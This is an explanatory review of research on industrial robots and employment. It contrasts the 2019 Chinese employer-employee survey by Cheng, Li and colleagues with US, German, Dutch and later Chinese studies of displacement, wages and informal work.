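# Robots and jobs in China and the West: Hongbin Li's evidence compared with US and European research

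## What the Chinese factory survey found about robots and workers

An industrial robot is a reprogrammable, multipurpose machine that does manual tasks such as welding or handling without a human operator. Economists distinguish two opposing effects of robots on jobs. The displacement effect is the fall in demand for labor when robots take over workers' tasks, and the productivity effect is the rise in demand for labor when cheaper production expands output and spending. For example, a car plant that installs welding robots needs fewer welders, but if its cars then become cheaper and sell better, it may need more people in assembly and maintenance, and its suppliers may hire too. Economists can't tell from theory alone which effect is larger, so they have to measure them.

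Researchers long studied robots using figures for whole countries or industries. *The Rise of Robots in China* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2019), an article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, used data from individual factories. Cheng, Jia and colleagues knew of no earlier research in any country on how firms adopt robots. Hongbin Li, a Stanford economist and one of the article's four authors, co-founded the survey behind it. Li's publications, listed in *China Labor, Income and Population* by SCCEI, Stanford's research center on the Chinese economy, deal mostly with Chinese workers and schooling and include a 2025 book with Ruixue Jia and Claire Cousineau on the national college entrance exam.

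The article is mainly about which firms adopt robots. Researchers can study that by comparing factories with and without robots at a single moment. The effect of robots on workers is harder to study because researchers also need some idea of what would have happened to the same workers without the robots. The article's best-known conclusion, that robots displaced few Chinese workers, is about this effect but is based on the simpler comparison.

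### Robots, wages and workers in China

China had 339,970 industrial robots in operation in 2016, more than any other country and 19 percent of the world's stock. The number had grown by an average of 38 percent a year since 2005. Cheng and colleagues took these figures from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR). In the federation's yearbook, *World Robotics 2025*, Müller (2025) put the Chinese stock at 2,027,190 in 2024, about six times the 2016 level and 43 percent of the world total. According to the IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, Chinese factories installed another 354,000 in 2025, or 59 percent of all new robots worldwide. That was more than China's total stock in 2016.

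Popa (2026) points out in *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* that the International Federation of Robotics' members include robot makers. The federation's stock figures are estimates based on suppliers' reports. China's totals also partly reflect the size of its workforce. The federation's *Robot Density Surges in Europe Asia and Americas IFR reports* gives China 166 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, compared with 449 in Germany and 1,220 in South Korea.

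Cheng and colleagues note that the robot boom came as labor was becoming scarcer and more expensive. Manufacturing wages rose 9.7 percent a year between 2005 and 2016. By 2015 an hour of Chinese factory labor cost about $3.30, more than in Vietnam, Thailand or Malaysia. The working-age population (ages 15 to 64) grew by 17.7 million in 2003, but its growth then slowed, and from 2015 it shrank. Yet manufacturing employment rose from 62 million in 2005 to 103 million in 2016, mostly because rural workers kept moving to city factories. Workers who lost tasks to robots in those years were therefore looking for work in a growing industry, which is easier than looking in a shrinking one.

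The state also encouraged factories to use robots. A 2013 ministry guideline set a target of 100 robots per 10,000 factory workers, and the "Made in China 2025" program raised it to 150 by 2020, triple the 2015 density. In 2015, Guangdong, the coastal province next to Hong Kong, set up a $150 billion fund for automation and robotics. Nobody had systematic data on how much subsidy reached the firms that bought robots, which is one reason a survey was useful.

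In Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), the federation says labor shortages still contribute to Chinese demand for robots, and it attributes the country's success partly to a national robotics strategy.

### How the survey worked

The China Employer-Employee Survey (CEES) covers manufacturers and their workers. Hong Cheng and Hongbin Li started it with Yang Du of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and Albert Park of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. The survey began in Guangdong in 2015 and expanded to the inland province of Hubei in 2016, when it first included questions about robots. All the firm-level results in the 2019 study come from that 2016 round, in which firms reported on 2015.

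The team drew 20 county-level districts in each province and then 50 firms in each district. At both steps, the chance of selection was proportional to the number of manufacturing workers. Interviewers visited the firms and tried to survey the first 36 eligible ones in each district. Of 1,326 eligible firms, 1,115 (84 percent) took part. In each firm, the team picked about ten employees at random from the staff list, two or three of them managers. The resulting sample had 8,848 workers, including 3,691 on production lines.

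This sampling method overrepresents large employers. The median firm had 160 workers, and a quarter had 520 or more. Without further weighting, the percentage of sampled firms that use robots, for example, is closer to the percentage of factory workers employed by robot-using firms than to the percentage of all factories that use robots.

Geography is the bigger obstacle to generalizing from the survey. Cheng and colleagues describe their data in the abstract as representative of the entire Chinese manufacturing sector, but in the body of the article only as "reasonably representative". The two surveyed provinces, Guangdong and Hubei, together held 17 percent of China's manufacturing firms and 26 percent of its manufacturing workers in 2015. Guangdong is the country's leading export base, and Hubei is an inland province to which industry was spreading. The survey left out the old industrial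 northeast and the Yangtze delta around Shanghai. The industries in which surveyed firms often used robots do closely match those with many robots in the federation's national data, with a correlation of 0.97. That is reassuring about the mix of industries, but it doesn't show whether a laid-off worker in the northeast fared like one in Guangdong, where other factories were close by.

SCCEI's *Rise of the Robots in China*, a short brief on the article, describes a larger sample of more than 2,000 firms in five provinces. That fits the survey's 2018 round, which added Jiangsu, Liaoning and Sichuan. The team was still cleaning the 2018 data when the article came out.

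### Which factories had robots

In 2015, 8.6 percent of the surveyed firms, or about 96 factories, used robots. All of the study's findings about adopters come from this group. Of these firms, 15 percent (about 14) had received a subsidy specifically for robots.

Cheng and colleagues then examined how firms that used robots differed from those that didn't. For each characteristic, they ran a regression, here a statistical comparison of firms of similar size and capital per worker in the same industry and province. (For firm size itself, the comparison holds only industry and province fixed.) The table shows the difference in the probability of using robots when a firm is one standard deviation higher on the characteristic. A standard deviation is a common measure of how widely firms vary. The 95 percent intervals are calculated from the published standard errors and extend 1.96 standard errors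 on either side of each estimate.

| Characteristic of the firm | Change in probability of using robots (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Number of workers | +8.3 | 6.3 to 10.3 |
| Wage cost per worker | +3.1 | 0.4 to 5.8 |
| Voluntary turnover | +2.7 | 0.2 to 5.2 |
| Manual tasks | +1.5 | 0.1 to 2.9 |
| Routine tasks | +0.6 | −0.8 to 2.0 |
| Involuntary turnover | −0.3 | −2.5 to 1.9 |

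Factory size had by far the strongest link to robot use. Robots were also more common where wages were higher, as one would expect if factories automate to save on labor. They were more common where jobs were manual, but routine work made no clear difference, which is surprising because many people had assumed that robots would replace routine work first. The authors suggest that robots had taken over dirty and hazardous manual jobs but could not yet do delicate routine ones at a reasonable cost.

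Some of these patterns are less certain when all the characteristics are included in a single regression, which covered 911 firms. The estimates for wage cost and manual tasks shrank, and their confidence intervals included zero. The estimate for voluntary turnover stayed at 2.7 percentage points. Firms whose chief executive belonged to the Communist Party were 4.8 percentage points more likely to use robots, which suggests that politics played some part. State-owned firms, if anything, used robots less.

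### Did robots push workers out?

The surveyed firms had high voluntary and involuntary turnover. In an average year, a firm lost the equivalent of 31 percent of its workforce to resignations and 13 percent to dismissals. Cheng and colleagues reason that if robots were replacing people, factories with robots would dismiss more workers than similar factories without them, but they found no such link. If factories buy robots because they cannot keep staff, those with robots should have more resignations, and they do. They conclude that "few workers have been displaced as a result of robot adoption".

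Factories with voluntary turnover one standard deviation higher than their peers were 2.7 percentage points more likely to have robots, with a standard error of 1.3 points. The data are reasonably consistent with any value from 0.2 to 5.2 points, so the link is probably real but could be close to zero. For dismissals, the estimate is almost zero, at 0.3 points less likely, with a standard error of 1.1 points. The data are consistent with anything from 2.5 points less likely to 1.9 points more likely. Only 8.6 percent of firms had robots, so a difference of 1.9 points would be noticeable. The survey therefore rules out a strong link between robots and dismissals, but not a modest one.

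The two intervals also overlap. The coefficients differ by 0.030. If the estimates were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.017, giving an interval from roughly −0.003 to 0.063. Both estimates come from the same firms, so the correct interval may be somewhat wider or narrower. Because this interval includes zero, the evidence falls just short of the usual standard for concluding that resignations and dismissals relate to robots differently.

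More precise estimates would still leave limits on what the comparison can detect. It covers only one year. The regression predicts robot use from turnover, and the authors assume the direction of cause, namely that resignations lead to robots and that robots would lead to dismissals. A factory that installed robots in 2012 and dismissed workers that same year could look, by 2015, like one that had never dismissed anyone.

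A firm can also shrink without dismissing anyone. At the average resignation rate, about 50 people a year would quit the median factory, which has 160 workers. If the owner buys robots and hires only 30 replacements, the factory loses 20 jobs with no dismissals on record. The people who lose out are those the factory would have hired, and they don't appear in the survey. High voluntary turnover makes this easy, and the factories that adopted robots had high voluntary turnover. The regressions also hide such shrinkage because they compare firms that had the same number of workers in 2015. A factory that robots had helped to cut from 300 workers to 200 is matched with one that had 200 all along.

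Robots might also cause some of the resignations, if people quit because the machines set a faster pace or because they expect to lose their jobs soon and prefer to leave early. The survey contains no direct evidence that this happened. If it did, part of the link between robots and voluntary turnover would be displacement, and the authors' strongest evidence would support the opposite conclusion. Managers and their teams also decided which departures to report as voluntary.

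The workers' answers give some support to the managers' account. Asked why they had left their previous job, 61 percent said they had found or wanted a better one, and another 21 percent left by choice for other reasons. Only 2 percent named downsizing. But the sample included only workers who had a factory job at the time of the interview, so it missed anyone who had lost a job to a robot and then gone back to their village or into food delivery.

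A further 14 percent of workers said their old firm had stopped production or restructured. The widest gap in the evidence concerns job losses at competing firms. A factory that cuts its costs with robots can take orders from a rival, which then lays off workers or closes. The survey cannot link those lost jobs to the robots that caused them, and it left out firms that had already closed. It therefore provides evidence only on what economists call firm-level effects, the changes in jobs at firms that adopt robots. Market-level effects cover a whole area or industry, including firms that do not adopt robots. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who found that robots lowered employment and wages in the United States, measured whole local labor markets.

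### Why officials, employers and workers accepted robots

Cheng and colleagues also noticed that the employers and employees they interviewed did not seem nervous about robots replacing workers, and that Chinese government documents promoting robots rarely mentioned the issue. The researchers offer a different explanation for each group.

Chinese officials saw robots as a way to cope with a shrinking labor force and strengthen the country. The authors quote a 2016 State Council plan that blames China's past defeats on missing earlier industrial revolutions. They also found 346 reports on industrial robots in ten years of *People's Daily*, the central government's flagship newspaper. These reports used terms for a robot, technological or industrial revolution 206 times and mentioned job replacement or unemployment 85 times, usually in a cheerful tone.

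One of those reports, from 2016, concerns Dongguan, a factory city in Guangdong that paid firms to replace workers with robots. By the end of 2015, 1,262 firms had applied for the money, and the report puts the reduction in jobs at 71,000. A deputy mayor nonetheless called it a misunderstanding that robots cause unemployment, because more than 75 percent of the firms had kept or increased their staff and other companies had quickly hired the few who left. Both claims can be true, since robots can remove many jobs while most firms that adopt them keep growing and the city stays short of workers. These are an official's figures in a party newspaper, so they are weak evidence, but they do show how robots can displace many workers from their tasks while unemployment stays low.

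Employers had the clearest reason to welcome robots, since they struggled to find and keep workers. To explain why workers put up little resistance, the authors point to the high rate of resignations, since someone who expects to leave within a year or two has less reason to fight over a machine. They also point to weak unions. Although 60 percent of the firms had a union, Chinese unions lack independence and do little wage bargaining, and firms with a union were not clearly less likely to use robots. The authors add that manual workers find it hard to make themselves heard in Chinese society. This last explanation is a reason not to treat the lack of resistance as good news, because workers who cannot object effectively may stay quiet whether or not robots hurt them.

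The article is about robot adoption, and its argument about displacement takes up only one paragraph. The authors describe their evidence as primarily cross-sectional and descriptive, call the work an initial step, and leave the question of how far robots substitute for people to future research. They also say that the short-run effects may differ from the long-run ones, and they planned to study this by returning to the same factories.

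## What US and European studies found about robots and jobs

Economists compare whole places to see how robots affect jobs outside the factories that buy them. In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) compared the 722 commuting zones of the mainland United States, which serve as local labor markets because most people live and work in the same zone. Between 1990 and 2007, employment and wages did worse in zones whose industries were adopting robots fastest. They concluded that robots caused the difference and, with further assumptions, that robots also lowered employment in the country as a whole.

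### How robots and workers share tasks

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, each industry makes its product by completing a range of tasks, such as welding, painting and inspection. Robots can do some of these tasks and people must do the rest. When robots improve, they take over some of the tasks people did, which is called the displacement effect. Suppose robots could do 20 percent of an industry's tasks and can now do 28 percent. People's share falls from 80 percent to 72 percent, a loss of one-tenth of their work.

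Two other forces can offset it. One is the productivity effect. The other is that the automating industry's product becomes relatively cheap, so the industry takes sales from other industries, which creates work in the tasks it has not automated.

The balance between jobs lost and jobs created depends heavily on how much money the robots save. A robot that costs only slightly less than a worker still takes over the worker's tasks, but it barely lowers prices, so it creates few new jobs. If the saving is large enough, employment rises.

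### How the US study measured exposure

Nobody had counted the robots in each commuting zone. Acemoglu and Restrepo instead calculated robot exposure, a measure of how many robots a place is likely to have received given its mix of industries:

Robot exposure = sum over all industries of (industry's share of local employment × industry's robot growth)

Robot growth here means the number of robots an industry added per thousand workers, minus the number it would have added if its robot stock had grown only as fast as its output. The robot counts cover 19 industries and come from the International Federation of Robotics.

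In a hypothetical example, the car industry adds 16 robots per thousand workers, the food industry adds 2, and other industries add none. In the town of Carville, 10 percent of workers make cars and 5 percent make food, so its exposure is 0.10 × 16 + 0.05 × 2 = 1.7 robots per thousand workers. In Farmville, 10 percent make food and none make cars, so its exposure is 0.10 × 2 = 0.2. Carville's exposure is therefore higher by 1.5 robots per thousand workers.

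A simple comparison of such towns could mislead. A recession in Detroit would reduce employment and also change how many robots its car makers buy, and a union that wins higher wages could affect both too. To isolate the robot growth that came from better technology, Acemoglu and Restrepo used robot growth in the same industries in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden. A recession or wage increase in Detroit is unlikely to make Danish factories buy robots. The five countries were ahead of the United States in robotics, partly because their workforces were aging faster. For the European measure, Acemoglu and Restrepo also used each zone's industry mix in 1970, before robots were common.

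With this method, one more robot per thousand workers lowered a zone's employment rate (private-sector employment as a share of the population) by 0.39 percentage points and its hourly wages by 0.77 percent, relative to other zones. The estimate implies that Carville's employment rate is about 0.6 points lower than Farmville's (1.5 × 0.39) and its wages about 1.2 percent lower. If Carville has 100,000 people and 60,000 workers, it has about 90 more robots than it would with Farmville's exposure and nearly 600 fewer jobs, or about six fewer jobs per additional robot.

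### Could something else explain the losses?

Places like Carville might have lost jobs even without robots, so Acemoglu and Restrepo tested whether the zones that robots reached after 1990 were already declining between 1970 and 1990. They found no such pattern, as the estimated link between later exposure and earlier employment changes was 0.006 points, with a standard error of 0.070.

Chinese competition does not appear to explain the job losses that Acemoglu and Restrepo attributed to robots, although it hit many US factory towns in the same years. The industries that adopted robots were mostly not those that faced the most Chinese competition. When Acemoglu and Restrepo accounted for Chinese imports and the decline of routine jobs, their estimate of the effect of robots hardly changed. They calculated that Chinese imports lowered US employment about two and a half times as much as robots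 did.

The car industry's share of local employment accounts for 67 percent of the variation in robot exposure between zones, so Acemoglu and Restrepo are largely comparing car towns with other towns. They split exposure into robots in car making and robots in all other industries, and found similar effects for both. But they acknowledge that other shocks to car towns could affect their results, especially after 2000, when car makers sped up their purchases of robots.

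In the main specification, manufacturing accounts for only about a third of the fall in employment. Most of the rest was in work that depends on local spending, such as construction, shops and personal services. When laid-off factory workers eat out less, for example, restaurants need fewer staff. About three-quarters of the additional people without jobs left the labor force, so the unemployment rate would miss most of them.

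### From local losses to national ones

Comparing Carville with Farmville cannot show the robots' total effect on both towns. If Carville's robots make cars cheaper, Farmville's residents have more money for other things. Shareholders who profit from the robots may live anywhere. The comparison leaves out benefits shared by places with and without robots, so adding up local losses would overstate the national loss.

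To estimate the shared benefits, Acemoglu and Restrepo used their model with trade between zones. They assumed, among other things, that robots cut the cost of a task by 30 percent, that one robot does the work of three people, and that buyers switch fairly easily between goods from different zones. That left two unknowns, how readily people give up work when wages fall and how easily a place can get more robot services. They chose values for these that made the model reproduce the local estimates, then used the model to calculate national effects.

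| Effect of one more robot per thousand workers | Local, relative to other zones | National |
|---|---|---|
| Employment rate | −0.39 percentage points | −0.2 percentage points |
| Wages | −0.77% | −0.42% |
| Jobs lost per additional robot | about 6 | 3.3 |

The United States added about 120,000 robots between 1993 and 2007. Applying the local estimate of jobs lost per robot to all of them gives 756,000 lost jobs, while the national estimate of 3.3 jobs per robot gives about 400,000. The difference, almost half of the loss, comes from the model's assumptions. The results change little when Acemoglu and Restrepo vary the assumed values within reasonable limits, but those tests keep the same basic model. They advise more caution with national estimates, such as the 3.3 figure, than with local ones.

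### What happened after 2007

Acemoglu and Restrepo ended their main study period in 2007 to avoid the financial crisis. Their estimates over longer periods suggest that the job losses later eased. They estimated that each additional robot per thousand workers lowered the employment rate by 0.59 percentage points from 2000 to 2007, but by 0.34 points from 2000 to 2014.

Altindag, Taha and colleagues (2026), in *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance*, applied the same method to 557 commuting zones for 2004 to 2016, using code that Restrepo shared. They mainly studied claims for disability benefits, which fell where exposure to robots was higher. They also found no fall in employment. One more robot per thousand workers was associated with an employment rate 0.10 points higher, and the 95 percent interval excludes a decline of more than about 0.02 points.

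That average combines a negative early effect with positive later ones: −0.19 points in 2004–2007, close to zero in 2007–2010, +0.14 in 2010–2013 and +0.20 in 2013–2016. The early figure agrees with Acemoglu and Restrepo's finding of losses, so the new study does not overturn their result for the period they studied. But the later figures make it risky to assume that 3.3 jobs are lost per robot in every decade, let alone every country.

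The re-estimate depends on the car industry at least as much as the original does. Car makers took 81 percent of new US robots between 2004 and 2016, and Altindag and colleagues calculate that their 19 industries provide only about as much independent information as two would. US car production collapsed in 2008–2009 and then recovered, so part of the later gain in car towns may be a rebound unrelated to robots. But if the car cycle alone explained the results, there should also have been heavy losses in 2007–2010, when the estimate was near zero. Altindag and colleagues checked that the car cycle does not explain their disability result, but they did not report the same checks for employment.

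### Europe: fewer factory jobs, but not always fewer jobs

Graetz and Michaels (2018) compared industries across 17 countries from 1993 to 2007 in *Robots at Work*. They estimated that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth, or roughly 5 percent over the period. They also found that robots lowered prices, which would be the first step in a productivity effect on jobs. They found no significant reduction in total employment, although low-skilled workers' share of employment fell.

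These results may reflect differences between industries more than the effects of robots. In *Robots at Work?*, Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner (2021) found the effects when they compared industries that adopted many robots with industries that adopted hardly any, but not when they looked only at the heavy users. Car making and textiles, for example, differ in so many ways that it is hard to attribute the gap between them to robots.

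Research from Germany is closer in design to the US study. In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) also predicted each area's exposure to robots from its mix of industries. They found that robots displaced manufacturing workers, but that new service jobs fully made up for the losses. An earlier version, *Adjusting to Robots* (Dauth, Suedekum and Woessner, 2018), covers 1994 to 2014 and finds the gains in business services.

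In Germany, the total number of jobs stayed the same, but who held them changed. Most of the adjustment fell on young people entering the labor force, while workers already at firms had more stable employment. German manufacturers seem to have shrunk largely by not hiring, which a survey about dismissals, like the Chinese one, would miss.

The German evidence also shows that studies of whole areas do not always find negative effects. In areas exposed to robots, local services shrank in the United States but grew in Germany. Both studies measured markets rather than firms, so that choice cannot explain the difference in results.

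### Growing firms and shrinking rivals

Studies of individual firms tend to find more favorable results. In *Robots and Workers*, Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025) used Dutch tax, trade and company records from 2009 to 2020. Compared with similar firms without robots, adopters increased output by about 15 percent and employment by about 4 percent, but the share of firm income going to workers fell by about 5 percentage points.

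Because the records follow individuals, Acemoglu and colleagues could separate workers whose tasks robots can do from everyone else. After a firm adopted robots, hourly wages for these workers, mainly blue-collar workers in routine jobs, fell by about 5.4 percent relative to similar workers elsewhere. Other workers gained about 3.4 percent. Much of these wage changes reflected differences in who worked at the firms. When the researchers compared each worker's own wages over time, the loss shrank to 1 percent and the gain to 1.5 percent.

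The Dutch purchase records are more reliable than managers' memories, but some of the firms counted as adopters may have bought only minor equipment. A firm counts as an adopter once it has imported more than about €2,500 worth of robots, while an industrial robot typically costs tens of thousands of dollars. The results were similar with other thresholds.

The records also show that when a firm's competitors adopted robots, its employment fell, although average wages rose. Michael Koch, Ilya Manuylov and Marcel Smolka found the same pattern in Spain, where firms with robots grew partly by taking business from their rivals.

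A hypothetical example shows how studying only the firms that buy robots can mislead. Two factories in one town make metal parts, and each employs 500 people. The first buys robots, cuts its prices and hires 20 more workers without dismissing anyone. The second loses orders and cuts 50 jobs. A researcher who surveys only the first factory would correctly find growth and no layoffs, while one who counts jobs across the town would correctly find 30 fewer, not including any losses in local shops.

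Comparing the two factories with each other is even more misleading. Employment grew by 4 percent at the factory with robots and fell by 10 percent at its competitor, so robots appear to add 14 percentage points to job growth, but most of that gap comes from the jobs they eliminated at the competitor. Firms that adopt robots also tend to be more productive than other firms and may already be growing faster, so the comparison overstates the benefit of robots further.

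Counting studies on each side is a poor way to settle the argument, because ten studies that find job growth at individual firms would not contradict one that finds losses across a local market. *Technology and jobs* (2022), a systematic review, found that 36 percent of robot studies supported a positive net effect on employment and 21 percent a negative one. Noah Smith, an economics blogger, argued in 2022 that the US result was an outlier and listed papers that reached the opposite conclusion. These counts are still a useful warning against relying on one famous paper.

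The 2019 study of China looked at departures from surveyed firms, while the US study covered all private jobs in an area, so both can be right. China could have had job losses on the US scale that the survey did not capture, but robots could also have created jobs elsewhere, as they did in Germany.

### What the US figure would mean in China

If each of China's 339,970 robots in 2016 had eliminated 3.3 jobs, the US national figure, China would have lost about 1.1 million jobs. That is 0.14 percent of the roughly 776 million people then in work.

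This calculation illustrates scale and is not an estimate for China. The 3.3 figure depends on US wages, US trade between regions and an assumed cost saving of 30 percent. Chinese wages were lower, so a robot may have saved less money and created fewer new jobs to offset those it replaced. But Chinese exporters could sell to the whole world, so lower costs may have expanded their output more. The US figure also varies between estimates. Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates for 1990 to 2014 imply about 2.3 jobs lost per robot, which would lower the Chinese total to about 0.8 million.

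Any of these totals would barely show up in national statistics. Chinese manufacturing gained 41 million workers between 2005 and 2016, an average pace that would make up for the loss of 1.1 million jobs in less than four months. National figures would therefore look much the same whether robots displaced nobody or displaced workers at the US rate. A better test is to compare Chinese cities with more and less exposure to robots, as later researchers did.

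## What later Chinese studies found about robots and jobs

Giuntella, Lu and Wang (2024), in *How Do Workers Adjust to Robots?*, compared Chinese cities in this way. They found that where exposure to robots was one standard deviation higher, workers were about 7 percent less likely to have a job, and those who kept working earned about 8 percent less per hour. Other researchers using the same household survey found no fall in employment, and studies of firms found growth. The worker surveys more consistently show a move into less secure jobs.

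### Following workers in cities with more robots

Giuntella and colleagues adapted Acemoglu and Restrepo's method to Chinese cities. They used each city's mix of industries in 2000 and, for the European comparison, nine countries instead of five. They then linked robot exposure to data from the China Family Panel Studies, a national survey in which Peking University has interviewed the same households every two years since 2010. They followed 7,098 people from 2010 to 2016, all of whom were aged 16 to 59 and working for wages outside farming in 2010.

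The survey follows the same people over time, so the researchers could compare each person's situation with their earlier one. They would therefore not blame robots for unemployment in a city merely because it has many poorly educated workers, who are often out of work.

One standard deviation more exposure to robots lowered the probability of having a job by 5.4 percentage points, from an average of 81 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 3 to 8 points. Unemployment rose by 4.3 points, so most of the additional people without jobs were looking for work. About 1 percent of workers left the labor force, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero.

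Among people who kept working, hours rose by 8 percent and hourly earnings fell by 8 percent, while annual pay did not clearly change. Giuntella and colleagues think people worked longer to make up for lower hourly pay, but the figures would look the same if employers had demanded longer hours for the same money. The evidence on earnings is also more limited than the evidence on employment, because it stops in 2014, covers 3,874 people and relies on their own reports of pay and hours.

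The estimates changed as the study developed. Giuntella and Wang (2019), in *Is an Army of Robots Marching on Chinese Jobs?*, included everyone aged 16 to 65. Giuntella, Lu and Wang (2022), in *How do Workers and Households Adjust to Robots?*, narrowed the sample to wage workers. All three versions show lower employment and hourly pay, but the result for hours worked varies between them.

| Effect of one standard deviation more exposure | Probability of having a job | Hourly earnings | Hours worked |
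|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 version | −3.6 points | −7% | no clear change |
| 2022 version | −6.2 points | −9% | +14% |
| Published article | −5.4 points | −8% | +8% |

The published article does not report how many robots one standard deviation represents. According to the 2019 version, exposure rose between 2000 and 2016 by 0.76 robots per thousand workers in the average city, 4.9 in Dongguan and 5.5 in Shenzhen, a center of electronics manufacturing. A standard deviation of about one robot per thousand workers would fit those figures, but this is a guess.

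If the guess is right, the estimated losses are very large. If wage workers outside farming make up half of a city's workforce, a fall of 5.4 points among them would mean 27 fewer jobs for each additional robot, compared with about six in the local US estimate. Robots may have done more damage in China, but such a large estimate is also a reason to suspect that the exposed cities were losing jobs for other reasons.

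Giuntella and colleagues tested several such reasons. Their results hardly changed when they accounted for each city's imports, exports and foreign investment. In the 2019 version, cities that later received many robots were not already doing worse between 1990 and 2000. The Chinese result also depends less on car-making areas than the American one does. In the 2022 version, electronics carried 37 percent of the weight in the estimate and vehicles only 7 percent, and the job losses remained when the researchers left out either industry.

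Construction accounted for another 23 percent of the weight, which is odd for an industry that uses few robots. The researchers do not seem to have tested the result without construction, so a building slowdown in some cities could explain part of the apparent effect of robots.

### Who lost work and how people adjusted

Workers with little schooling lost the most. Among those with a middle school education or less, a one standard deviation increase in robot exposure reduced employment by 9 percent. The loss was 3.5 percent for high school graduates, and people with at least three years of college had no clear loss. Employment fell by 9 percent among workers aged 45 to 59 and by 5 percent among younger ones. Men lost more than women in both employment and hourly pay.

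Young people responded to robots by getting more training. In a typical year, 4.1 percent of the sample took a technical or work-related course, and greater exposure to robots raised that share by 1.1 percentage points. The increase was 4.2 points for people aged 16 to 24, while those over 45 did not train more. Giuntella and colleagues found no change in political education classes, which teach no job skills, so a general rise in course-taking does not explain the result.

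Early retirement, which the researchers define as retiring before 60 for men and before 50 for women, rose from 0.4 to 0.6 percent of the sample. For every hundred workers, about one more took a course and 0.2 more retired early, while five fewer had a job. Training and early retirement can therefore account for only a small part of what happened to the people who lost work.

In the 2022 version, greater exposure to robots also made a household about 10 percent more likely to have debts other than a mortgage, and household spending did not fall. Parents in exposed cities were more likely to send their children to tutoring and other after-school classes.

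In the 2019 version, Giuntella and Wang analyzed about 8,000 strikes and protests recorded between 2011 and 2016 by China Labor Bulletin, a Hong Kong labor rights group. Provinces more exposed to robots had more of them, especially protests over layoffs and closures. The count is rough because the group collected its reports mostly from social media, and the published article does not repeat the analysis. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that workers accepted robots as calmly as the interviews in the 2019 factory survey suggested.

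### Growth at firms that imported robots

Studies of firms have found more positive effects. Freeman, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The cause and consequence of robot adoption in China*, identified firms that imported robots between 2001 and 2012, when more than 80 percent of China's robots came from abroad. Rising minimum wages led firms to adopt robots, particularly large firms and those with a lot of routine work. Adopting robots raised firms' productivity, employment, average wages and market share.

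In an earlier version of the work, Freeman (2020) also estimated that one robot replaces about 15 workers in China, five times the figure Acemoglu and Restrepo assumed for the United States. This estimate is compatible with the growth in employment because a firm can hire more workers than its robots replace.

Suppose a factory with 1,000 workers buys ten robots. If it kept making the same amount, it would need 150 fewer workers. But if lower costs bring in enough orders to create 200 other jobs, it ends up with 1,050 workers. The displacement effect is 150 jobs, the productivity effect is 200, and a study of the firm's total employment would find a gain of 50.

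The gain in market share came at the expense of rivals, as it did in the Netherlands and Spain. The rivals in China may not have shrunk, because much of Chinese manufacturing was growing fast in those years. Still, the result can't show that robots added jobs in China as a whole.

Wang, Jiang and Li (2024), in *Revenue Effect of Industrial Robot Imports*, found that wages rose mainly at foreign-owned firms and in industries that rely heavily on capital or technology.

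### Steady employment but less secure jobs

A factory worker who loses that job and starts delivering food still counts as employed, so researchers have to look at the kind of work people do to see the change. Several studied informal employment, which broadly means work without the contract and social insurance that come with a regular job, and can include some self-employment.

Chen, Zhao and Zhao (2022), in *Robots and Informal Employment*, used the same household survey and source of robot data as Giuntella and colleagues. They found no effect on total employment but a clear rise in informal work. People with little education became less likely to hold a regular job at a large firm and more likely to start a small business because they had no better option. Linghu (2025), in *The impact of robots on informal employment*, used the survey's 2014, 2016 and 2018 rounds and also found more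 informal work, with no significant effect on unemployment or the size of the labor force.

Lin found in *Robots and Informal Employment in China* that one more robot per thousand workers raised the share of informal employment by 1.16 percentage points between 2010 and 2018. In a city with 500,000 workers, 500 more robots would thus mean about 5,800 more informal workers.

Lin found that the increase in informal work came from people who had held formal jobs, not from people entering the workforce, such as students or those returning to work. Workers whom robots displaced tended to move out of manufacturing or into less routine work. Zhu, Li and Fu (2024) also found that robots pushed workers from formal jobs in industry to informal jobs in services, and that robots had no effect on movement the other way. Low-skilled workers and people in smaller cities were the most affected.

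These four studies all use the China Family Panel Studies, so their findings are not independent. *Automation, Employment Stability, and Labor Market Precarity among Low-Skilled Workers in China*, a paper for the American Sociological Association's 2026 meeting, supports them with data from a different survey, the China Labor-force Dynamics Survey for 2012, 2016 and 2018. As robots spread, low-skilled workers became slightly more likely to have a full-time job but much less likely to have a secure one with a contract. High-skilled workers saw almost no change in security. The paper's explanation is that firms with more machinery made fewer long-term commitments to staff and relied more on short contracts and agency workers.

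Although job quality got worse in some respects, VoxChina's *Robots as Guardians* credits robots with making Chinese workplaces safer. Serious workplace accidents fell from 0.218 per thousand people in 2013 to 0.040 in 2019. Many things could explain this national decline, so the evidence for robots' role comes from comparing cities with more and less exposure to them. The safety finding is consistent with the 2019 survey, which found that Chinese factories used robots for manual work, some of it dirty and dangerous.

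### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they counted different people. Freeman and colleagues counted jobs at firms that imported robots, including those filled by new employees. Giuntella and colleagues followed people who were already wage workers in 2010, wherever they worked. If a factory lets a 50-year-old go and hires two young migrants from the countryside, employment rises in the firm's records and falls in the sample of existing workers.

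Total employment in a city should capture both changes. In 2019, Giuntella and Wang found no clear effect of robots on it across 245 cities. The estimate is too imprecise to be reassuring, because its 95 percent interval runs from a fall of 0.48 standard deviations to a rise of 0.26. They found job losses at state-owned employers, though only weakly significant ones, and none at private firms. This is puzzling because the 2019 factory survey suggested that state-owned firms, if anything, used robots less. The city statistics also leave many migrants out of the population count, and Giuntella and Wang advise caution.

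The choice of sample can't fully explain why the results differ, because Chen and colleagues and Linghu used the same survey as Giuntella and colleagues but did not find the same fall in employment. Linghu's data begin in 2014, after some of the early losses may have happened. Linghu also used a probit model, which usually compares different people, while Giuntella and colleagues tracked changes in the same person. It isn't clear which of these choices matters most. Until it is, the 7 percent figure is better treated as one of several estimates than as the Chinese counterpart of the US result.

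The period matters for firms too. The importers that Freeman and colleagues studied bought their robots before 2013, when China had few of them and factories were expanding. Most of China's robots arrived later, as manufacturing growth slowed. A firm with plenty of orders can use robots to produce more, but if orders fall, it is more likely to use them to cut staff.

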